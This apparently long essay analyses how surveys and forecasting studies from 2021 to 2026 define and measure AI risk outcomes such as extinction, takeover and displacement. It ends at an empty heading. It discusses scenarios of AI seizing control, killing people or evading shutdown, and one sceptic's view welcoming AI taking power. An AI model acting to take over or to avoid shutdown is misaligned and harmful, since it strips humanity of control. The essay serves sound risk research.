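In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

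This is close to an event question, because it has a deadline and doesn't require anyone to say how bad the outcome would be. But some respondents included a value judgment in their interpretation of "disempowerment". One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another reserved the word for futures in which few or none of our values survive, and excluded deliberately handing power to a successor species that shares many of them. A third, by contrast, put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but noted that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

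If all three expected AI systems that share many human values to end up running the world, the third respondent would include that future, and the other two might well leave it out. The published comments don't show how many of the 59 read the word each way, and the organisers didn't ask about extinction separately.

Like AI Impacts' wording, the question also leaves unclear whether permanent rule by a few humans counts as human disempowerment. This is the danger that the most respondents wanted the field to direct more resources to. Of the 59, 43 said it should put more effort into preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state.

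The surveys can't support the conclusion that the field's level of worry barely changed between 2021 and 2026, even though their medians are similar.

| | Bensinger, 2021 | Summit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Cause | Too little safety research, or AI not doing what people wanted | Any |
| Deadline | None | 2100 |
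| Respondents | 44 | 59 |
| Median | 20% and 30% | 25% |

A pandemic that killed everyone would count in the summit survey even if AI had nothing to do with it. A prosperous future in which humans kept control but wasted most of their opportunities could count only in Bensinger's survey. Some of the summit's respondents would count a comfortable future under AI rule as disempowerment, but Bensinger's respondents would count it only if they thought it much worse than the alternative. The samples also differ, and AI advanced enormously between the two surveys. In both surveys, a typical respondent, who had chosen to work on these risks, answered between 20% and 30%, while colleagues gave answers close to both ends of the scale.

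AI Impacts' 2023 question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years is a better comparison for the summit's. Its median was 5% and its mean 14.4%, both less than half the summit's respective figures. Most of this gap probably reflects who answered, because the outcomes are similar, though the summit question also covered causes other than AI and was asked more than two years later. The summit's organisers say their sample probably leans towards people who had already decided these risks deserve attention. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them influential memos to read before polling them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

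### What people mean by P(doom)

In conversation, most people ask for a P(doom) without specifying the outcome as carefully as either survey did. Tim Tyler, an online commenter on AI risk, says he began using the term in about 2009. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion in 2021, and it spread widely after ChatGPT came out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, dislikes the habit of asking for a P(doom), though some people assumed he had started it. He would prefer to ask people for the smallest policy they think would be enough to prevent extinction.

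Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complains that "P(doom)" can refer to AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by a takeover or the loss of all value in the future, which he thinks have quite different probabilities. He doesn't object to asking for the probability of AI takeover, which is an event question. Another commenter had seen people give a P(doom) of 45% alongside a 20% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of takeover. Someone who heard only the 45% might think it was the chance that everyone dies.

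Because the term is ambiguous, a low P(doom) can also leave out an enormous catastrophe. One critic of the term recalls meeting people who put their P(doom) at about zero because they thought AI might kill 99.999% of humans but would keep a few thousand alive for science. Others don't count a gradual loss of power because it seems too slow. Some people mean the next five or ten years, and others mean the whole century. Some also report what their own reasoning implies, while others adjust for the views of people they respect.

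A more pointed criticism is that the ambiguity lets speakers defend the modest claim that AI probably won't kill us while listeners hear the bolder claim that the future will probably go well. Suppose AI systems leave humanity the Solar System and take the billions of other galaxies that humans could have reached. Many people wouldn't call that doom, since everyone is alive and may be living well. In Bostrom's sense it could still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity has permanently lost nearly all of its potential. According to this argument, a P(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90% or even 98% chance of existential catastrophe.

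A stated P(doom) can also lead listeners to overestimate how likely the speaker thinks extinction is. Someone might give a very high P(doom) that includes mild forms of disempowerment, without saying that they think extinction is only 50% likely.

Several people objected to the Solar System example. One said that hardly anyone worries about losing galaxies they never had, and that it would be absurd to group this with everyone dying violently. Another replied that the outcome needn't be an existential catastrophe even in Bostrom's sense, if the AI systems did something worthwhile with the other galaxies. A third thought AI systems would probably look after the universe better than people would, and so worried about doom but not about existential risk as Bostrom defines it.

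There is little evidence that speakers exploit the ambiguity on purpose. The main example is an interview in which Ben Mann of Anthropic put his "x-risk" at between 0 and 10%, and even the critic who cites it isn't sure that Mann meant Bostrom's definition. A speaker who means extinction and a listener who assumes Bostrom's definition will misunderstand each other even if neither is being evasive.

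### The case for a rough number

Liron Shapira, who asks guests for their P(doom) on his show *Doom Debates*, accepts much of this criticism but still defends the question. He says that if everyone's answer were between 10% and 90%, debating 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests either give a figure far below that range, such as 0.1%, or get stuck on whether such probabilities make sense. He thinks the answer may carry only about one bit of information, but an important one. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball debated AI policy, Tegmark put his figure above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Shapira thinks this difference largely explained why they wanted different policies.

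Others make a similar defence. One commenter said that two people who answer 50% may mean different things, but both answers are alarming. Another observed that some AI safety researchers are cheerful and never mention that they expect to die, so asking for a number is the quickest way to find out. Words are no more precise than numbers, since a climate scientist and an AI researcher might both call a risk "high" while having very different probabilities in mind.

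This defence works well when everyone in the conversation would be horrified by a takeover. For them, differences between definitions might move an answer from 20% to 45%, but rarely from 0.1% to 90%. The defence fails for respondents who are indifferent to a takeover. Carla thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover but would honestly give a P(doom) of 0%, so Shapira's test would group her with people who think advanced AI will stay under control. Shapira wants to know whether his guests take the prospect of takeover seriously, and Carla's answer would wrongly suggest that she doesn't.

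A follow-up question would fix this, and Shapira can ask one in a long interview. But a list of P(doom) figures collected from interviews and social media usually leaves out the follow-up.

### One person's several numbers

Christiano's figures of 22% and 46%, mentioned earlier, come from a 2023 post called *My views on "doom"*, in which he tried to clear up confusion about his own views by giving separate probabilities for separate outcomes. Rearranging the parts of the larger number gives several candidates for his P(doom), all from the same set of beliefs:

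| What "doom" means | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| AI takeover, or extinction without one | 31% |
| Any irreversible damage to humanity's future | 46% |

The first two are probabilities of events. The third adds the 15 points for dystopias and other lasting failures, and a forecaster has to use value judgments to decide which futures count. Someone who shared Christiano's predictions but thought most dystopias would be tolerable might answer 35%. Someone who also welcomed AI takeover could give an even lower number.

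The figures in the table do not determine the probability of extinction. It would be 9% if no takeover ended in extinction, all of it from routes that involve no takeover, and 31% if every takeover ended in extinction.

How often a takeover would kill people is therefore a separate and important forecast. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, guesses that if AI takes over, about half of the people then alive will die on average, and that the chance of literal extinction is around 25%. He counts only extinctions that the takeover causes within 300 years, and leaves out cases in which humans make an informed choice to die out or to change into something very different. Shlegeris mostly agrees with these figures and puts the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Together these imply a chance of extinction of

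35% × 25% ≈ 9%

from a takeover in that period. Shlegeris could thus report a P(doom) of 35% or 9% without changing his mind about anything, and neither answer would involve a judgment about how bad the outcome is.

### The warnings of September 2026

Within about a day of each other in September 2026, two well-known researchers made public statements about different outcomes. One resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligence put human lives at risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, then said there was more than a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade, according to The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026).

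In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called the figures a rough way to communicate how big he thinks the problem is. He treated deaths as a possible consequence, writing that if humans permanently lose control of superintelligence, "most people could die".

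Anyone could recognise Hubinger's outcome if it happened, whatever their values. The same is nearly true of Christiano's, but "catastrophic" is a value judgement, while "irreversible loss of control" is a description. A respondent who was indifferent to losing control could agree that it had been irreversibly lost but deny that this was catastrophic. This hardly matters in context, because Christiano plainly regards any permanent loss of control as a catastrophe, but it would matter if a survey organiser copied the phrase into a questionnaire.

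The similar figures don't show that Christiano and Hubinger agree. Comparing them requires knowing how likely Christiano thinks it is that a loss of control would kill everyone. If that probability were 25%, as Greenblatt estimates, Christiano's 15% over three years would imply a chance of extinction of a little under 4%. He could then be more or less pessimistic than Hubinger, depending on how much risk he sees in the following seven years.

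News coverage reported Hubinger's event accurately but was less careful with the probability, period and conditions. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) included both the event and "more than" in its headline. The News International wrote "within the next decade" in its text but "within the decade" under its headline, which could mean by 2036 or by 2030. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" from the headline and said the figure applied "without proper safeguards". That condition could make a large difference, because a 10% risk if nobody takes precautions is much less alarming than a 10% risk that accounts for the precautions people will probably take.

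Coverage of Christiano's statement blurred the outcomes. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented it as support for a warning about extinction. The summary under the headline quoted Christiano's own words about loss of control, so an attentive reader could have noticed the difference. The headline has some basis in his remark about most people dying, but that is not extinction, and his percentages were for losing control. Someone who read only the headline and later saw the 15% could easily take it for his probability of extinction.

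In an essay published in October, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The estimate takes only one sentence and still names the event and the cause, though it gives no deadline.

In November, Christiano gave new figures. Constantin (2026) named the event, AI takeover, in the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reported the same 10% for one year, and a figure near 50% for three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. Patel (2026), who interviewed him that month in *Paul Christiano*, summarised his view as a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, if nothing slows AI down. The one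 in three figure is the probability that such a system exists, not that it overthrows anyone.

| Christiano's statement | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control (September) | One year | None | 4% |
| Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control (September) | Three years | None | 15% |
| AI takeover (November) | One year | None reported | About 10% |
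| AI takeover (November) | Three years | Companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |
| AI able to overthrow the government (November) | One year | No slowdown | About 33% |

The rise from 15% to nearly 50% is weak evidence that Christiano changed his mind, because the later figure is conditional on companies doing nothing, while the earlier one covers everything he thinks might happen. The rise from 4% to 10% is better evidence that he had become more worried, since both figures cover one year and neither has a stated condition. Even that comparison works only if "AI takeover" and "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" are the same event, which they probably are for Christiano.

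## Two forecasting studies on extinction and displacement

The organisers of a forecasting tournament have to define each outcome in advance, or nobody could score the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose co-founder Philip Tetlock ran the tournaments that identified the first superforecasters, has applied this rule to existential risk in two studies. Both replace words like "doom" and "extremely bad" with numbers of people. The later study also includes a question about AI displacing humans that doesn't mention death.

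### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar explains, in a summary written with the institute, that they worked through four stages that rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The summary reverses the group sizes, listing 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

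The tournament used two main outcomes. A catastrophe meant that over a tenth of those living when a five-year period began were dead when it ended. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Participants gave the probability that AI would cause each by 2100, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report on the follow-up study, list the medians:

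| Caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' figure is about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Experts gave higher probabilities for every extinction risk in the tournament, but the difference was largest for AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

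Nobody can score the long-range forecasts yet, but by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the short-range questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says the superforecasters underestimated it more. Language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than either group had expected. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, while the median superforecaster had expected an AI to first win gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

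That is a reason, though only a modest one, to trust the superforecasters' low numbers on AI somewhat less, particularly where they depend on slow progress. It is modest because a person can underestimate test scores and still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

### What a death toll leaves out

Ada, Ben, Carla and Dev made the same forecast in the earlier example but disagreed about what was "extremely bad". In the tournament, all four would have put extinction at 5%, their shared probability that AI takes over and humans die, provided they expect it before 2100. Carla's indifference can't affect her answer, because she only has to say how many people will be alive.

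Under the tournament's threshold, a future in which AI spares a few thousand humans for science would also count as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survived. Some people leave such a future out of their P(doom).

But neither question captures the other 15 points of the shared forecast. Both questions depend on population, so a takeover that leaves humans alive but powerless counts as neither extinction nor catastrophe unless it also kills a tenth of humanity within five years. Someone who was certain that AI would take over peacefully by 2050 could answer 0% to both questions, and so could someone who thought AI would never be powerful enough to take over. The median superforecaster thought AI was very unlikely to wipe out humanity by 2100, but the results don't show whether she expected humans or AI to be in charge.

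### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't spent enough time on the arguments about AI, or had heard them from the wrong experts. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in *Risk Analysis*.

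The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other 11, called "concerned" in the paper, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them, and the organisers expected them to answer above 10%. The organisers chose both groups for their disagreement, so the gap between them does not measure how far experts and forecasters disagree in general.

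The study lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. On these calls, both had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

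The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The forecasts converged slightly, mostly for reasons other than the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

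The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 ideas for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, remove only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement either.

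### A collapse lasting a million years

"Existential catastrophe" in this study doesn't have Bostrom's meaning. It covers three outcomes, of which the last two must begin before 2100:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years.
- The human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years.

All three are descriptive. The output threshold is also very low. One sceptic calculated that the economy would have to be more than 99% smaller than today's to meet it, which implied that at least 85% of people had died. The sceptic had been treating the threshold as a separate way for things to go wrong, and lowered their forecast after realising how extreme it was.

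The study still makes one value judgment by not counting it as an existential catastrophe if all humans chose to become digital, even though no biological humans would remain. Presumably the organisers think people who choose such a change haven't suffered a disaster. Unlike "extremely bad", this exclusion applies the same judgment to every respondent, so it can't make two people with the same forecast give different answers.

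The Forecasting Research Institute had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, which includes permanent dystopias and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It says in the comments under its summary that it couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether either had happened. Its advisers from the worried side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

A commenter named Ryan disagreed. He expected that, by default, the economy would grow rapidly after a takeover and whoever was in power would keep some humans alive. In one of his scenarios, AI systems kill hundreds of millions of people while taking over, then leave the survivors a tiny fraction of the world's resources, still enough to support a very large population. In another, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything. Neither scenario comes close to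 the study's thresholds. He estimated that the study's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover, so someone with his view who thought such a catastrophe 20% likely would answer 5%.

One worried participant in the study lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans survive. The participant then put 10% on such a takeover, which accounts for the whole reduction. They still thought an AI takeover about as likely as before, though a reader could mistake the lower forecast for growing optimism about human control.

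The organisers checked whether the strict definition was producing the disagreement by also asking how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1% and the median worried participant 32%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer together than the ones for existential catastrophe. The ratio between the medians is smaller, at 32 instead of about 170, but the gap is larger, at 31 percentage points instead of 20. On either measure, the groups disagree about much more than whether a catastrophe would leave a few survivors.

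### The next thousand years

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of futures. The resulting survey divided the period to 2100 into outcomes that excluded one another, six of which the authors grouped together as bad. These are the medians for the six:

| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
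| AI causes extinction that nobody intended | 0.01% | 3% |
| AI, or people using it, cut the population to under half its 2023 level, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI without human direction | 2.5% | 1% |

Participants then gave the chance that at least one of the six would happen in each of three periods, or that none would happen for a thousand years:

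| At least one bad outcome | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The paper subtracts the last row from 100% to get each group's estimated chance of a bad outcome over the thousand years, which is 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. The sceptics' total is a little uncertain, because their medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, which would put the two groups practically level. The two totals can differ because medians of separate answers needn't sum to the median of the total.

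80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) takes this to show that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. That is fair if "catastrophe" has the survey's broad meaning. The sceptics' 7.6% probability of catastrophe by 2100 comes almost entirely from misery and a smaller population, not extinction. The published results don't break down the later periods by outcome, so the sceptics' 30% and the worried group's 40% could largely refer to different outcomes.

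The well-being outcomes are an unusual way to include badness in a forecast. They are based on the *World Happiness Report*, in which people rate their own lives from 0 to 10. The study ranks countries by their average rating and uses the score of the middle country, which in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at 5.684. A fall below 4 would mean that people in a typical country rated their lives far worse than they do now.

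This is an event question about other people's value judgments. The forecaster predicts how people living in that future will rate their lives, and doesn't have to decide whether a surveillance state is tolerable or whether AI rule is degrading. The organisers set the cut-off at 4, and Carla and Ada could agree on the probability that the score falls below it, just as they could agree on the probability of rain.

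If no humans are left, nobody can rate their own life, so the survey lists extinction separately and counts it as bad without asking anyone. That works well for adding up the outcomes the authors cared about, but an average life rating can't show how bad extinction would be or how it compares with a score of 3. The measure also leaves out any AI systems with lives of their own, and those lives matter a great deal to some people who wouldn't mind being replaced.

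A more practical problem is that powerless people may be content. If AI ran the world and kept humans healthy, entertained and free from work, people might rate their lives 9 out of 10. That future would fall in the survey's best category, powerful AI with well-being above 8, alongside futures in which humans stayed in control. This would satisfy Ben but not Ada. An AI system able to take over could probably also persuade people to report being happy.

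The worried group gave that best category a median probability of 38%, against 13.5% for the sceptics. The sceptics put more on middling well-being, and 20.4% on people developing powerful AI but not deploying it widely, compared with 4% in the worried group. The sceptics expected AI to change less, at least this century, so their low risk estimates don't seem to come from expecting a wonderful AI future.

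### When AI displaces humans

Participants in the survey also gave the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The statement also described AI as having at least as much power relative to humans as humans held over other species in 2023.

The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never", which the authors take to mean that those three saw a less than 50% chance of displacement ever happening.

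Both groups expected powerful AI long before 2450. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave several reasons for a delay of centuries between that point and displacement. They thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy what they had built. Some expected humans and AI to merge gradually, in a way that didn't fit the survey's categories.

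Rosenberg and colleagues point out that not all participants would necessarily see displacement as negative, and some said they didn't. The question therefore helps separate a forecast of when displacement will happen from a judgment about whether it would be bad, since someone who welcomed AI rule and someone who dreaded it could both answer 2045.

The institute had wanted the displacement question to measure something narrower. It explains in the comments that it added the question partly because some participants and early readers saw "AI takeover", not mass death, as the main danger. The question was its attempt to define takeover, and the two median years are the resulting forecasts. The institute concedes in the report that its definition "may not match people's intuitions about what AI futures are good or bad".

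Ryan objected that this question covered too much. He asked whether displacement included people deferring to AI advisers that really represented their interests, slowly enhancing themselves until they became artificial intelligences, or carefully choosing AI successors to control their resources. The institute called the question "highly imperfect" and agreed that its wording allowed for good outcomes in which humans chose to rely on AI advisers, and that it was ambiguous about humans merging with AI.

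As a definition of takeover, the survey's statement lacks any mention of consent. It covers only how much power AI has, not how AI got it.

Ryan proposed adding a condition to the definition, that the AI systems in control either weren't meant to be successors or had turned out to be importantly misaligned, for example because the people who appointed them would regret it. He called it unfortunate that the definition had to be so complex. The condition also reintroduces some evaluation, since a forecaster would have to predict whether people would regret their choice. But the people in the scenario would make that evaluation, not the forecaster, as with well-being. Ryan also suggested a simpler question, whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. That question is purely about power, though it would also count benevolent rulers whom humans had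 chosen.

The question works better as a forecast of displacement in the neutral sense than its authors' apologies suggest. The two medians are 405 years apart, and none of the ambiguities Ryan raised could plausibly account for most of that gap. However, the forecasts date from spring 2023, and the sceptics' reasons relied heavily on AI developing slowly. The tournament's superforecasters have since been least accurate about the speed of AI progress.

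### Timing, probability and values

Comparing forecasts of the same six bad outcomes over different periods gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement is about timing. The groups are about 27 percentage points apart for the period before 2100 and 10 points apart over a thousand years, so the gap is nearly two thirds smaller over the longer period. One sceptic said their view of existential risk from AI would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

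The remaining 10 points, and the enormous difference over extinction, mostly reflect disagreement about probability. The worried group thought advanced AI was very likely to develop goals that humans would obstruct. The sceptics thought AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. One wrote that nobody would go to the effort of hunting down every last cockroach. Many sceptics also thought extinction would take a long chain of failures, while the worried group thought humans would survive only if many things went right.

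Differences in values could hardly have produced the gap between 0.12% and 20% directly, because the question was about extinction and collapse, and even a respondent who was indifferent to these outcomes would have had to count both. The sceptics' comments also don't suggest they were indifferent to human deaths. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high.

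At least one sceptic welcomed AI taking power, writing that a vastly superintelligent AI would do so "of course" and that they would be very surprised, and in most situations upset, if it didn't. They expected such an AI to have at least somewhat pro-human values, because people would train it on human data and it would develop from earlier systems that shared those values. In giving a low forecast of catastrophe, they were therefore predicting that humans would survive, but not that humans would stay in control.

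It is impossible to say how many sceptics agreed, because a median year of 2450 means only that at least half of those who answered thought displacement by 2100 was less than 50% likely, and some of them could still have given it a 30% chance. Neither study asked participants how bad displacement would be, though superforecasters have answered a similar question about the last step of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for AI risk.

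Oddly, values could affect answers more in the worried group. Someone who held both of the group's median views would think it at least 50% likely that AI displaces humans by 2045, but only 20% likely that AI causes extinction or collapse by 2100. She would therefore see at least a 30% chance of a future in which AI is in charge and humanity has neither died out nor collapsed. Asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, she could answer 20% if she thought all such futures were fine, but would have to say at least 50% if she thought they were all disasters.

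## The monthly expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The tournament and its follow-up surveyed people in 2022 and 2023. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that it surveys about once a month and plans to keep running for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

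The institute looked for experts a government would likely consult, such as highly cited AI researchers, contributors to leading models and think-tank staff. It weights the answers so that each of the four fields counts equally. Experts receive $2,000 a year, and accurate forecasters can also win prizes.

The prizes are partly meant to deal with a problem close to the one in mixed questions. Murphy and colleagues warn that people may use a survey to express their preferences instead of their beliefs. For yes-or-no events, the institute therefore uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If a panellist believes the probability is q but states p, her expected penalty is

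q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p = q. Someone who shades a forecast because she likes or dislikes the outcome should expect to do worse. But this only works if somebody can eventually check the answer.

In 2026, the institute used three separate questions to ask about the size of AI's impact, whether that impact would be good or bad, and how likely AI was to kill a large share of humanity. A question about "extremely bad" outcomes combines all three.

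### How large an impact

For size, the institute used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. The blogger thezvi, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes Silver's explanation that the original Richter scale measures the energy an earthquake releases and is logarithmic. Silver's version ranks technologies in a similar way. Panellists gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by the end of 2040. These are the average answers from April and May 2026, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

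| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9 | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 8 | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 5 to 7 | Windshield wipers, the VCR, credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |

Like an earthquake's magnitude, a level on Silver's scale doesn't measure harm or benefit. Level 10 is for an event that "alters the fate of the planet". The rise of humans did that, and it greatly harmed many other species. The institute's 2023 question about displacement also used humans' power over other species as its comparison. A panellist could therefore choose level 10 for an AI takeover without saying whether it would be good. She could also choose it for a future in which humans stay in charge and AI cures nearly every disease.

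The question asked about AI's "net impact on human society", and "net" could mean benefits minus harms. On that reading, a disastrous takeover would need a negative score, which the scale doesn't have. "Net" could also mean the overall size of the change. This fits the level descriptions better, since they use words like "disruptive" and "altering", and the examples include cars and social media, which have done plenty of harm. The institute told panellists that it would never score the question because it is "inherently subjective", and offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

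The answers might still give a loose upper limit on the probability of takeover. If a panellist thinks any takeover by 2040 would alter the fate of the planet, her probability for level 10 must be at least as high as her probability of a takeover by then. If every expert read the scale that way, their average probability of takeover by 2040 would be 11% at most. If some would put a takeover at level 9, the limit could be as high as 35%. The answers give no limit for anyone who took "net" to mean benefits minus harms.

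The institute first asked the question in summer 2025. Among those who answered both then and in the later survey, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. They might have become more hopeful, more frightened or some of each.

### Good or bad for the United States

In the same survey, the institute asked what overall impact AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 57.5% expected a somewhat or very positive impact, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public.

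These are shares of people, not probabilities. Ada, from the earlier example, could answer "positive" because things will probably go well, or "negative" because a 5% chance of everyone dying outweighs the rest. Carla, who has the same forecast but doesn't mind a takeover, has no such reason to answer "negative". People with very different forecasts can also give the same answer. Someone who is certain that AI will make Americans slightly richer might choose "somewhat positive", and so might someone who sees an 80% chance of paradise and a 20% chance of extinction.

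Murphy and colleagues had criticised a very similar question from the Pew Research Center for having no measurable outcome. The institute's version has the same weakness, though it is a reasonable way to compare experts' mood with the public's.

Follow-up questions about particular abilities give some idea of the reasons for the overall answer. Of the experts, 68.4% thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Since 57.5% expected a positive impact overall, at least a quarter must have expected both, so they were weighing a serious harm against benefits they considered larger. That weighing is a value judgment, which the percentages don't measure. The share who thought AI would make people better at making difficult decisions was 58.3%. This is a forecast about skill and is little evidence about disempowerment, because people could become better at making decisions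 even if their decisions no longer affected what happened.

### A tenth of humanity

The question about deaths is much easier to interpret. In May and June 2026 the institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI, using the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. Panellists answered under two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans. The conditional medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the unconditional ones from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

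| Median expert, AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. The median expert attributes about two thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe this size to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

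As in the tournament, the question covers only deaths, so a respondent's indifference to a takeover can't affect the answer, and a bloodless takeover doesn't count. The threshold is a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people, so a takeover could kill many people and still not count. AI errors that set off a nuclear war could count even if no AI system ended up in charge.

Some of the experts' low answers seem to depend on the threshold of a tenth of humanity killed. Some panellists wrote that they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed that many people. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

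The same survey also included a question about whether at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, which is close to Dev's fear of a permanent human dictatorship. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classes only two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that the number will reach four. That could happen without anyone dying, and forecasters don't have to judge how bad it would be. But the question covers only human governments, and they needn't be permanent.

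### When 23% was not a probability

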